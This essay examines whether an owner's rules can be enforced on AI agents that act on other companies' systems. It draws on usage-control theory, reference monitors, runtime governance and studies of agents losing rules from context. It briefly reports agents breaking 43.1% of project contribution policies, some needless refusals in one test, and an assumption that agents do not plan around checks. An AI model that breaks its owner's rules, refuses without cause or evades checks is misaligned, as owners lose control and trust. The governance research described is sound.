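# Can behavioral constraints travel with AI agents across systems they do not control?

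## What it means for a rule to travel with an agent

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. It searches, fills in forms, sends messages and places orders, choosing each step based on the result of the last. The agent's owner, the person or organisation that sets it to work, usually gives it a goal and some rules, such as a spending limit, a list of people it may write to, or a ban on some kinds of conduct. A policy is one or more of these rules. While the agent stays on its owner's computers and uses only its owner's files, the owner can enforce a policy much as it enforces any other security rule. But much of the work worth giving to an agent takes place on systems that belong to a host, which is either the party whose computers run the agent or the party whose service the agent calls.

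An owner's policy can partly stay in force on a host the owner does not control, depending mostly on who does the checking. An owner can send a rule to almost any host, and the rule will hold fairly reliably if the host has its own reason to check it or if the check runs inside something the host cannot alter. Otherwise, the owner has to rely on finding breaches afterwards, on a contract, or on the host's concern for its reputation. Some rules are hard to turn into a check wherever the agent runs.

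Take a small furniture maker that sets an agent to buy timber and fittings and to book deliveries to customers. The agent has four rules:

1. It may spend at most 500 euros on an order.
2. It may give a customer's address only to the delivery firm.
3. It must see that the delivery firm deletes the address after 30 days.
4. It must never mislead a seller.

An employer would give a human buyer much the same rules on the first day. There are four rules because they differ a good deal in how far anyone can enforce them on another party's system.

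### Three ways across the boundary

In the simplest case, an agent runs on its owner's server and calls another party's service, as when the maker's agent sends an order to a timber merchant's website. The maker controls the instructions, the list of tools and the software that connects the model to the outside world. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, call that software the harness. It turns the model's output into actions and can hold approval checkpoints, so an order for 600 euros can be stopped before it leaves the maker's server. Once the order is sent, the merchant controls what happens to it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the research, note that cancelling an agent's credential does not cancel requests it has already submitted, and that nobody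 can take back information a recipient already has. They also warn against treating one permission as another. For example, the agent's permission to look up a customer's address in the maker's files does not determine who else may see it.

The agent can also delegate part of the task, with limited authority, to another party's agent. Suppose it asks the delivery firm's agent to arrange transport for a wardrobe. The maker controls the wording of the request, the authority that goes with it and the data attached to it, while the delivery firm controls its own agent's model, instructions and tools, and decides whether that agent may delegate further. Reid and colleagues count this opacity among the main risk factors when agents deal with each other across organisations, because neither side can inspect the other's agent and each side keeps its own logs. Two companies may also share a message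 format with a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" but mean different things by it, in which case each agent acts on its own reading and no error appears. Zhou and Zhang describe another problem: if an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one, they can buy two items between them without either exceeding its limit.

In the remaining case, the agent's software, instructions or model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) run on another party's computers. The maker might rent space from a cloud company, or a marketplace might require buyers' agents to run on its own machines. On an ordinary computer, whoever runs the machine can read or change the agent's instructions, edit its memory or remove the checkpoints in the harness. The owner chooses what to send, but after that controls only what the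 host allows. A firm that runs its own harness but rents its model through an online service is already partly in this position. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo observe that the infrastructure under an agent greatly affects how anyone can identify and authorise it.

Besides who controls the machines, it matters what agreement, if any, governs the connection between agents. Reid and colleagues classify each deployment by the two agents in it that share the least governance. An organisation fully controls the links within it, a contract or a platform's terms can govern a link between organisations, and a link to an agent on the open web may not be governed by any agreement. The maker's agent can send the same order to a merchant the firm has traded with for ten years and to a seller it found that morning, but the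 maker's position if something goes wrong will be quite different.

### The checker

An owner would like to have what computer security calls a reference monitor at the boundary. This is a checker that stands between every program and whatever the program tries to use, be it data, a device or another program, and compares each request with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building systems around a reference monitor because the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and feared that one of them would write a program to take the machine over. Anderson required that the checker be tamper-proof, that it run on every request, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they would have no grounds for believing that it works.

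Real systems fell far short of this standard. Anderson examined a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. The hardware suspended that check for most of the time that the operating system was working on a user's behalf. The operating system could not be relied on as the checker instead, because it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

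An enforcement point is any place where software compares a proposed action with a policy and allows or stops it. A reference monitor is an enforcement point that meets Anderson's requirements. The harness on the maker's server, the merchant's order system and the maker's bank can all serve as enforcement points. The model is a poor candidate. An agent whose instructions include the 500-euro limit may nearly always keep to it, but nobody can test a large model completely, and text the agent reads during a task can change what it does. NIST's two contributors likewise hold that "model-only" guardrails are not yet fully equipped for the security problems that agents bring.

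Anderson also assumed that the system could always identify its users, that somebody guarded the hardware and the communication lines, and that the machine worked properly. The Air Force could arrange all that because it ran the machine, and the person it distrusted was a user. An owner whose agent runs on a host's computer has the opposite problem, because the host controls the hardware and the owner may have reason to distrust the host. Anderson saw part of this problem in the networks of the day. Computers accepted messages from one another on the "questionable basis" that the sending machine was secure, and a hostile user who gained control of one could compromise the whole network. The study left that problem to further research.

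With agents, it is hard to ensure that the checker runs every time, even when everyone behaves well. Zhou and Zhang note that one action by an agent can set off effects across tools, other agents and outside services. For example, an order for oak boards might lead to a card payment, a credit check and a message to a haulier, each on a different company's computers. Each company might have its own enforcement point or none.

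### Arriving, applying, checking

For a rule to travel with an agent, it has to reach the enforcement point in a form that the software there can use, the software has to apply it to the agent's action, and someone, preferably the owner, has to be able to tell whether that happened. Any of these steps can fail.

Zhou and Zhang describe a rule that fails to arrive although every component works. A user allows an agent to send one particular summary to one person, Alice. The system records this correctly and then issues the agent a credential that merely permits sending mail. The mail service verifies the credential, which is genuine, and would deliver the summary to Bob just as readily. They write the condition that this system breaks as

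α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the policy that the user approved, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) is everything those controls let through. The function α translates these effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of everything the policy permits. Everything the controls let through must be something the policy permits, and a delivery to Bob is not. Controls that block too much prevent some useful work but don't break the policy. When a rule concerns totals or the order of events, the sets must contain whole histories instead of single actions, because only the combined history of the two purchasing agents shows that they bought one item too many.

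A rule can also be recorded in the right database and have no effect. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its procurement agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which takes days, someone notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent should confirm its authority again just before it commits, and that the marketplace should allow a cooling-off period.

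It is difficult to tell afterwards whether a host applied a rule, because the evidence is split among organisations. No single organisation sees the whole chain when agents delegate across organisations, as Reece (2026) points out in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a problem statement for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The participants' records must therefore fit together, and nobody should be able to alter them unnoticed. Reid and colleagues would have each participant sign the record of what its own agents did, but they note that a signature commits the signer to the record without proving that the action took place. If the delivery firm signs a note that it deleted the customer's address, the maker can produce the note in a dispute but still cannot confirm the deletion from it.

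Sometimes the owner cannot even tell whether its order went through. Suppose a purchase request times out and the owner then withdraws the agent's permission. Zhou and Zhang observe that this blocks a second attempt but does not show whether the first succeeded, so the owner has to treat the item as possibly bought until the seller answers.

### Agents between organisations in 2026

Agents already do business with other companies, though they often deal with people there. According to Reid and colleagues, agents from the company Pactum negotiate with human suppliers on behalf of Walmart, within preset limits. Agents from HappyRobot bargain over freight rates by phone and email for firms such as DHL, again mostly with human carriers. In January 2026 Mastercard launched its Agent Pay service in Australia, where holders of certain bank cards can authorise an agent to complete a purchase, and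 the merchant and the banks can each recognise that an agent made it. Reid and colleagues' study, which drew on interviews with a selection of companies, found that in mid-2026 firms rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. So agents already call other companies' services, but delegation from one company's agent to another's is mostly still to come.

Standards bodies regard the matter as unsettled. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking which standards existed for managing agents' identity and access and how they might have to change. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In July the IETF held a session on whether to form a working group for communication between agents.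 *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* records strong support for the view that the problem is worth solving and support for forming a group, but participants did not support the initial scope as written. Reece's August draft, an individual submission and not an IETF position, finds no widely deployed mechanism that lets one organisation independently verify, without calling back, authority that began in another organisation and passed through several agents, while also allowing that authority to be revoked and its use audited.

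In *Cross-org policy federation above identity* (2026), a design note marked "proposed", Microsoft's engineers assume that each side knows for certain whose agent it is dealing with, and ask whose policies then govern the interaction. In their design, a call goes through only if the policies on the agent's side and the service's side both allow it. However, the check runs on the service's side, where the host's software reads a signed statement of the owner's constraints. The engineers left for later a full treatment of what happens to data after it crosses between organisations and of chains of three or more organisations.

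## Usage control: which rules can be enforced after release

Ordinary access control checks a program's permission once, when it requests a file, and doesn't restrict what the program then does with the contents. That was never enough for a record company selling songs or a hospital sharing patient files, since both care about what happens to the data later. Usage control extends access control to what happens during and after use. Researchers developed much of its theory with these kinds of data in mind, but it also applies quite well to an agent's orders and a customer's address.

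### Checks before and during use

Usage control goes back to UCON, which *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) proposed as a common foundation for access control, copyright protection and privacy. In UCON, a subject tries to exercise a right on an object, as when the maker's agent tries to order a load of oak. The system can apply three kinds of test. An authorization compares attributes of the subject and the object, such as the agent's credit and the price of the oak. An obligation requires the subject to do something, such as accept a licence agreement or keep an advertisement open. A condition concerns the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. Each test can run before use, during use, or both.

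Use can also change attributes, which Park and Sandhu considered a critical difference from most earlier proposals. Reading an e-book might reduce the reader's credit, which then affects what the reader may open next. They combined the type of test, its timing and the timing of any update to derive 16 basic models that they thought useful in practice.

They write the simplest of these, authorization before use, as

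allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Here s is the subject, o is the object, r is the right, ATT(s) and ATT(o) are the attributes of the subject and the object, and preA is the test. The arrow means that the system allows the use only if the test came out true. A request that passes this test may still fail another one.

The maker's limit of 500 euros an order fits this form easily:

allowed(agent, goods, order) ⇒ limit(agent) ≥ price(goods)

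With the limit set at 500, an order for 420 euros passes and one for 600 fails. However, two orders of 300 euros placed a minute apart both pass. If the maker wants to cap the total, it needs an attribute that changes, as in Park and Sandhu's example of a customer with pre-paid credit. The system compares the price with the remaining credit and, on allowing the order, makes the update

credit(agent) = credit(agent) − price(goods)

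Suppose the agent has 500 euros for a whole wardrobe and spends 320 on oak. It has 180 left, so a 200-euro order for hinges fails, even though the order is well under the limit for a single order. If two agents share the credit, both might read the balance before either order reduces it. Park and Sandhu mention that an update may need a lock to prevent this, but they leave such details to whoever builds the system.

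For authorization during use, they drop the test at the start, so the system allows every request. They write the rule for ending a use as

stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

The sign ¬ means "not", so the system stops the use once the ongoing test, onA, fails. An order is over in a moment, so an ongoing test adds little to the 500-euro limit. It matters more if the agent consults a database of timber prices that charges 2 euros a minute against a pre-paid 40 euros. The database's software reduces the credit each minute and ends the session after 20 minutes. Park and Sandhu expected that systems would often combine ongoing tests with a test at the start, as this database probably would. *Integrating Usage Control into Distributed Ledger Technology for Internet of Things Privacy* (2023) describes how a more recent system works. Components called attribute managers fetch the current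 values, the system evaluates the policy again, and if it finds a violation, it sends the enforcement point a message revoking access.

The database company has a good reason to run these tests because it wants its 2 euros a minute, but the delivery firm has less reason to restrict its own use of a customer's address. Park and Sandhu state that enforcing control on the recipient's computer requires a trusted computing base and a reference monitor on that computer. A trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for any of the security to hold. A reference monitor is the tamper-proof checker that Anderson described. Park and Sandhu don't go into how to get either onto someone else's computer, and they note that the attributes must also come from a source that the system can trust. The maker could therefore write its rule about the address in UCON's notation,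 but the notation wouldn't make the delivery firm apply it.

The duty to delete the address after 30 days doesn't fit the core model, because Park and Sandhu's obligations fall due before or during use. People commonly use the word for later duties too. *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, by Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, rewrites UCON in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and divides each use into the time before, during and after. In this version the system makes no decisions after use, and the paper leaves duties that arise then to future work on administration. Park and Sandhu treat a monthly bill similarly, as a "global obligation" that can affect only future requests. The maker could still use such an obligation to refuse another address to a firm that had not accounted for the last one.

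### Sorting the duties

*Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006) focuses on data that one party, the provider, has already released to another, the consumer. It uses the term provisions for requirements about the past and present, which ordinary access control can handle, and obligations for requirements about the future. Examples of obligations include bans on storing data for more than 30 days and on passing it on.

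Obligations can be sorted by what the provider can do about them. An obligation is controllable if the provider can ensure that the consumer keeps it. This depends on the mechanisms available, such as trusted hardware or software that the provider knows will behave in a certain way. An obligation is observable if the provider can't prevent a breach but can detect one, for example through an audit, a reliable log or a watermark that shows where an illegal copy came from. Any other obligation is trusted-only, which means the provider can do little more than ask the consumer for a commitment and perhaps send a reminder later.

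To turn a list of wishes into a policy that it can enforce, the provider goes through four steps:

1. It picks out the obligations that its mechanisms can control, and notes which mechanism applies to each.
2. It divides the rest into those whose breach it could observe and those whose breach it could not.
3. It weakens as many of the unobservable ones as it can until a breach would show.
4. It gives each observable obligation a means of observation and a compensating action to take after a breach.

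The compensating action might repair the damage, lower the consumer's trust rating or start a lawsuit. Pretschner and colleagues compare this with traffic lights. The police can't stop drivers from running a red light, but they can install a camera and send a fine.

Their example of weakening is close to the maker's third rule. It is hard to see whether someone has really deleted data, but there may be a technical way to show that the deletion command ran. They require that any breach of the weaker obligation also be a breach of the original. If o is the original and o′ the weaker version, then

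¬o′ ⇒ ¬o

If the delivery firm never ran the command, it presumably still has the address, and a penalty would be fair. But if the firm ran the command and kept a copy in a backup, it would satisfy o′ and break o. The requirement therefore protects a consumer that met its obligation, but misses some breaches.

When a consumer asks for data, the provider sends it the terms, including the penalties. The provider releases a copy and starts watching for breaches only after the consumer accepts them. A consumer that passes the data on becomes a provider itself. In the article's example, a mobile network that gives a subscriber's location to another company must also pass on the subscriber's demand for deletion. A delivery firm that uses a subcontractor would be in the same position.

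The maker's four rules sort roughly as follows:

| Rule | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most 500 euros an order | Controllable | The harness or the bank can refuse before any money moves |
| Give the address only to the delivery firm | Controllable up to the moment of release, mostly trusted-only afterwards | The harness can restrict who receives it from the agent, but the firm can copy it |
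| See that the firm deletes the address after 30 days | Observable once weakened | The firm can supply a log of the deletion command, and the maker can act if none arrives |
| Never mislead a seller | Trusted-only, except for a few parts | Software can check some statements against records, but not the overall impression |

Strictly speaking, the spending limit is a provision, since it is checked before each order. Enforcing it also depends on who controls the enforcement point. When the agent runs on a host's computer, the maker can't rely on the harness to enforce the limit, but the maker's bank could still refuse the payment.

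The second rule becomes a different kind of rule once the address leaves. A watermark can help trace a leaked film, but a street address is too short to hide one in, and many other companies may have the same customer's address on file. If a rival furniture shop starts sending the customer advertising, the maker will have trouble showing who supplied the address. An audit of the delivery firm might show it, if the firm agreed to one.

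With the fourth rule, the maker may have a complete record of what its agent wrote and still not know whether a seller was misled. It can derive narrower rules from this one, such as a ban on citing a rival offer that does not appear in the maker's files. Citing an invented offer would certainly mislead the seller, so the ban passes the test for a weakened rule. But it would miss a message that makes only true statements but leaves out the one fact that mattered.

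Pretschner and colleagues expected the first systems using their scheme to appear in fairly closed settings such as banks, mobile networks and public administration, partly because some of the parties there would be likely to breach obligations by accident rather than on purpose. An agent buying from a seller it has just found can't assume this. They also said that nobody yet had a good general way to describe what existing mechanisms could control or observe, which is the information the sorting starts from.

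### What a monitor can stop

Even a checker that works perfectly cannot enforce every policy. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it if the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which roughly require that some definite bad thing never happens. The term comes from the study of computer programs and has no special connection with AI safety.

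A safety property has to meet three requirements. It must be possible to judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs the program might have had. A breach must show after a finite number of steps. And no later step may repair a breach. If P is the test that a run must pass, τ is the run so far and τσ is the same run with any continuation σ, then

¬P(τ) ⇒ ¬P(τσ)

Schneider's simplest example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor records only whether the program has read a file and, if it has, blocks any attempt to send. The maker could adapt this rule so that once the agent has opened a customer's record, it may write only to the delivery firm. Schneider warns that the monitor must recognise every way of sending a message, or the formal rule won't match what the owner meant. The monitor must also be able to stop the program, and the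 program must not be able to alter the monitor. The owner can't count on either condition on a host's ordinary computer, and trusted hardware is meant to solve this problem.

A guarantee that the seller will deliver after payment isn't a safety property. However long the maker has waited, the timber might still arrive tomorrow, so the breach is never final. With a deadline, a breach can become final, but a monitor that can stop a program still can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds a general theory on this observation by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In one of its examples, a policy forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by blocking the logins. In another, a system must deliver something within three units of a request. No monitor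 of this kind can enforce that, because the breach happens at a tick of the clock, which the monitor can't prevent.

The 30-day rule has the same form as the second example. On the thirtieth day, a monitor at the delivery firm could detect that nobody had deleted the address, but shutting down the firm's computer would leave the address on the disk. Basin and colleagues mention more powerful monitors that can insert actions. One of these could delete the address itself if the firm let it run on that computer with authority over the firm's files.

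Breaux, Antón and colleagues reached a similar view in *Enforceability vs. Accountability in Electronic Policies* by studying security laws and company manuals. They hold that a system can enforce an obligation in advance if it makes a permission depend on meeting the obligation, and if the obligation can be breached only by using that permission. For example, a system can enforce a duty to classify documents before sharing them by refusing to share unclassified ones. But the delivery firm breaks its duty to delete by doing nothing, so there is no request to refuse. That leaves what they call accountability, and they point out that by the time anyone imposes a penalty, the system is already in an unwanted state.

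The ban on misleading sellers fits Schneider's requirements badly. Suppose the agent tells a timber merchant that another yard has offered a lower price. Whether this is true depends on facts outside the run, which the monitor may not have. If the statement is only vague, the agent's next message might clarify it and so repair the breach. If the rule also covers intent, enforcing it requires working out what the agent would have written had the facts been different. That means comparing one run with others, which no monitor of this kind can do.

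An owner can always enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider notes that a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, but it may block acceptable conduct. For example, an agent that can send only an order form with a product, a quantity and a price has little opportunity to mislead anyone, but it also can't haggle, and haggling may have been the reason for using an agent.

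### Judging the whole path

Schneider's monitor takes account of what the program has already done. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) says that most access control on agents doesn't, and recommends that owners judge each proposed action in light of the agent's whole path, meaning the sequence of steps it has taken so far. Reading a customer database is harmless, and so is sending an email, but an email sent just after reading the database may leak customer data.

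They define a policy as a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

in which A identifies the agent, P is its path so far, s* is the action it proposes to take next, and Σ is a record shared among all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. The function must always give the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision later. An owner who wants a second AI model to read the agent's messages for misleading statements can have one, but Kaptein and colleagues count the second model's verdict as another step in the path.

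In this scheme, an instruction in the agent's prompt isn't a policy, because it makes some paths less likely but can't block a forbidden action. Static access control can block actions, but it usually checks only the agent's identity and the type of action. An agent with permission to read the database and send email could therefore leak data, because these checks don't distinguish proper from improper uses of the two permissions together. This criticism applies less to UCON, whose changing attributes can record some of the agent's history. In fact, Kaptein and colleagues suggest that a working system should keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched, instead of rereading the whole path each time.

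One of their sample policies uses that value. If the agent has read data with a sensitivity of 3 on a scale of 5, any message to an outsider scores 3/5, or 0.6. As they write it, the score is the same whether the message goes to the delivery firm or to a timber merchant, so the maker would have to add the recipient to the rule. To combine several policies, they calculate

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

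If another policy gives the same message a score of 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.68. The owner chooses the scores at which the system allows an action, pauses it for human review, or ends the task. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can add up. If twenty policies each give an action a score of 0.05, the combined score is about 0.64, and the system might block the action even though every individual score is low.

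The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. It describes a product from Kyvvu, a company two of the authors are affiliated with. That product treats the scores as a measure of seriousness, because nobody yet has the data to turn them into real probabilities. The proposal also assumes that agents don't study the checks and plan their way around them, an assumption the authors call fragile.

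When an agent works on other companies' systems, an owner who can intercept each action before it happens can prevent a breach. If the agent runs as a third party's service that supplies only logs, the owner can only evaluate the path afterwards. Kaptein and colleagues regard evaluation after the fact as a fallback, and they leave open how several organisations could share a record like Σ, given the questions of trust and liability.

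### Usage control for agents

Researchers are still extending usage control to new settings. *From Access Control to Usage Control with User-Managed Access* (2026) adds usage control to an existing web standard. Under that standard, a file's owner sets its policies on a separate authorization server, and the computer that holds the file rejects any request without a token from that server.

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, call UCON the closest ancestor of their proposal, but say it did not account for a subject that chooses its own operations, or for effects in other people's systems. They propose that the owner authorise a set of effects for each task instead of a list of tools. These effects could include how much money the agent may spend and who may learn a given fact. They prove that a shared spending limit holds even when several agents buy at once, as long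 as the system reserves the money in a single, uninterruptible step. Their proof that the checks work assumes that each tool comes with a true description of its effects, but when the tool belongs to a seller, the owner often has to trust the seller's description. Wei and Xiong have not yet measured how their design performs in operation.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) returns to the duties that UCON left out. It describes a prototype that attaches duties to permissions. For example, when the prototype lets an agent install software, it also registers a duty to tell the head of security, sets a deadline and raises an alarm if the deadline passes. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. The prototype always issues the duty, but it relies on deadline tracking and later audits to check whether the agent fulfils it. Joshi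 and colleagues plan to accept signed receipts as proof, such as one from a government office confirming that a bank has filed a report. That receipt is fairly good evidence because it comes from the party that received the report. A receipt for deleting the customer's address would be weaker evidence, because only the delivery firm could issue it, and the firm is also the party with the duty to delete.

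Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, builds on UCON's continuing checks to deal with permissions that go out of date while an action is waiting. In one example, a trading agent gets approval for an order, but while the order is queued, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's limit. Shajari numbers each state of the agent's authority, and the enforcement point rejects the order because it carries the number 41 when the current number is 42. This works only if the enforcement point guards the place where the action takes effect, which for the maker will often be the seller's or the bank's computer. Shajari tested the design on simulated trading and doesn't claim that it would prevent harm in other fields. Shajari adds that writing a requirement into the system does not guarantee it if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it,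 and that many social and ethical requirements are of this kind. The maker's rule that the agent must not mislead sellers is probably one of them.

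## Rules carried inside the agent: instructions and training

When nobody outside an agent can reliably check that it follows a rule, its owner can still write the rule into the text the agent reads, or a developer can train the model until it tends to behave as the rule requires. Neither method needs special software on the host's side, so both suit an agent that works across many companies' systems. But both depend on the model's own behaviour. Researchers have measured in some detail how well models follow written rules, and the results vary a lot with the model, the rule and the task.

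### The rule as a file

Most owners write their rules in ordinary language, either in the system prompt (the standing text a model receives before any request) or in a file the agent loads when it starts work. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a more formal version, a structured file that accompanies a deployed agent and that both people and software can read. A card has ten sections. Two identify the card and describe where the agent works. Five cite the laws and company policies behind the rules, state the rules, list duties such as recording a customer's consent, specify what to log and for how long, and set performance targets. The other three cover changes to the card, its links to outside standards such as the EU AI Act, and related documents.

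Each rule names a subject, an action, a resource and a condition, and has one of three effects: allow, deny, or require escalation, which means that a person must decide. In Mavračić's main example, an agent makes payments for a bank's customers over a British payment network. It may pay up to 2,000 pounds to a familiar payee if the customer has passed identity checks and the risk score is below 0.7. It must ask a person if the risk score is higher, or if a payment of 1,000 pounds or more would go to a new payee. It must refuse if a sanctions check finds a match. The maker's spending limit would take two lines in this format:

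| Subject | Action | Resource | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent | place_order | goods | amount <= 500 | allow |
| agent | place_order | goods | amount > 500 | require_escalation |

A program called a validator checks each card before use. It confirms that all ten sections are present, that dates and version numbers have the right form, that the card doesn't expire before it takes effect, and that every rule has one of the three permitted effects. It also compares sections, for example to check that the agent will log the evidence its rules require. But the format treats a condition as plain text, and none of the checks Mavračić lists concerns its meaning, so the card would still pass if its maker typed 5000 instead of 500. The listed checks don't look for gaps between rules either. The three payment rules above don't cover a low-risk payment of 2,500 pounds to a familiar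 payee, which is too large for the first rule and doesn't trigger the other two.

A valid card also enforces nothing by itself. Mavračić expects a gateway, placed between the agent and the services it uses, to read the card and apply its rules. Mavračić also suggests that an agent could read its own card and check each action against it. This could work on a host with no gateway, but it would be only as reliable as the model's reading of the card. The bank's card sets a target of 1% for payments that break the policy, so it allows for some breaches.

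The card could also hold the maker's fourth rule. Mavračić would include ethical rules, such as a ban on manipulating users, and have software quantify and log compliance. Something would still have to recognise a misleading message, and putting the ban in a structured file doesn't do that.

### What owners write in practice

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the instruction files of 64 popular software projects to find out how many of their rules could be enforced by software. An AI pipeline split the files into 2,116 statements and labelled them, and people reviewed a sample of 100. Of the statements, 1,361 (about 64%) were policies, and the rest described the project. Seventeen percent of the policies concerned only matters such as the agent's reasoning or its style of communication. A computer system could in principle observe whether the agent followed the other 83%,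 though it would often have to inspect a file's contents or remember the order of events.

Only about a quarter of those observable policies contained everything needed to write the check. "Run the full test suite before committing" is observable, but someone first has to work out which command runs the tests in that project. Software could check roughly 22% of all the policies from their text alone. The maker's rules have the same problem. The 500-euro limit is complete, but "only the delivery firm" isn't, because a checker would need to know which email addresses and accounts belong to the firm. When an agent works on another company's system, the host may be the one holding that information.

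Many products don't attempt a separate check. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026. Of the 14 policy layers they count, 5 put the rule in the model's prompt and rely on the model to comply, with no other enforcement in that layer. Wang and colleagues consider this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". Ordinary users are the most likely to get this kind of enforcement because they write rules in plain language, while developers can write rules that a separate program applies. A small furniture firm without a programmer is probably in the same position as ordinary users.

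Every product in the survey kept people involved rather than relying on the model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Usually, people approved actions or limited what the agent could reach. These protections are part of the harness, which a host running the agent can change.

### Getting the rule in front of the model

A rule in a file can affect an agent's action only if the model has the rule in its context when it chooses the action, and sometimes the agent never opens the file. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026) gave agents 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects, told them where each project kept its rules for contributors, and instructed them to look there first. The agents searched for the rules in only 28.9% of runs. They solved more than 80% of the tasks but broke 43.1% of the policies that applied. When the researchers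 collected the rules in a single local file and told the agents to read it, compliance rose by an average of 8.75 points, so failure to find the rules explains only some of the violations.

These agents were in much the same position as an agent visiting a host with its own rules. An agent can't rely on habits it picked up elsewhere, because only 12 of the 823 policies in the study had a close match in another project, and some conflicted. Django, for instance, requires an issue number in the message that accompanies each change, while Flask prohibits one.

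A model can also lose a rule after reading it. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the harness drops or summarises older material to make room. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, calls a rule's survival through this process policy-carriage integrity, and describes three ways it can fail. The harness may drop the rule. A summary may weaken it, so that "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" becomes "cleanup artifacts when appropriate". Or the words may survive but apply to the wrong thing, for example if the maker's permission to share one customer's address were used for another's.

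Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, varying where the rule stood and how full the available space was. The measure of fullness was

ρ = T / B

where T is the length of the ordinary task material and B is the space available for it. Once ρ exceeds 1, the material no longer fits. Rules in a protected part of the prompt survived at every level tested, up to ρ = 3. Rules that stood in the ordinary conversation did much worse. Under one of AutoGen's trimming methods, 15% survived at ρ = 0.5 and none at 0.75 or above. In OpenHands, all of them survived up to 0.75 and none from 1 upwards, whether the software dropped old material or summarised it. The recorded tasks themselves never came near these levels, with a maximum ρ of 0.113, so the study shows what happens when space runs short but not how often it does.

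For the maker, a limit set in the system prompt at the start is fairly safe. An instruction added halfway through, such as "don't use that haulier again this week", is more at risk. If the host runs the harness, the host also decides which text to protect.

In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro had five models make 90 attempts at tasks in which an unsafe action was available, and they never proposed it. This is weak evidence that agents behave safely after losing their rules, because the rule was missing or altered in only 20 of the attempts, and the tool descriptions still contained hints of the policy in all 90. Thirty attempts ended in malformed output or a needless refusal. Even if the 20 attempts with a missing or altered rule were independent, a count of zero would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of nearly 14%. Santos-Grueiro therefore claims only that the frameworks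 can lose rules, and leaves open what agents do afterward.

The suggested remedy is for the harness to check, before each call to the model, that all applicable rules fit in the space reserved for them, and to stop if they don't. A harness without this check carried on with incomplete rules in 25 of 48 test cases. With the check, it stopped in all 25.

Information can also be lost when agents delegate work. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, had agents handle 100 variations on a bank's customer checks, under rules such as freezing an account when a name may match a sanctions list. In some runs, a single agent did everything. In others, the case passed through three stages, or a coordinator gave parts of it to other agents, and each agent saw only a written summary of what another had found. Every agent in the main experiment had the bank's full rules, but the summaries often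 left out the facts that made a rule apply.

Li and Wang counted how many of these facts were lost across two handoffs. With Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open model, the three-stage version lost 9 of 16 and the coordinated version lost 22 of 26. With gpt-4.1-mini, the losses were 1 of 30 and 1 of 18. The single agent lost none, since it had no summaries to write. Li and Wang didn't test the strongest models, and the two they did test completed the task within the rules in only 8 of 596 attempts, so the figures may not hold for more capable agents. The same problem could arise between companies if the maker's agent told the delivery firm's agent where to take a wardrobe but left out the customer's request to have the address deleted. The second agent would then break the rule by keeping the address, with no record of the request.

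### From reading to acting

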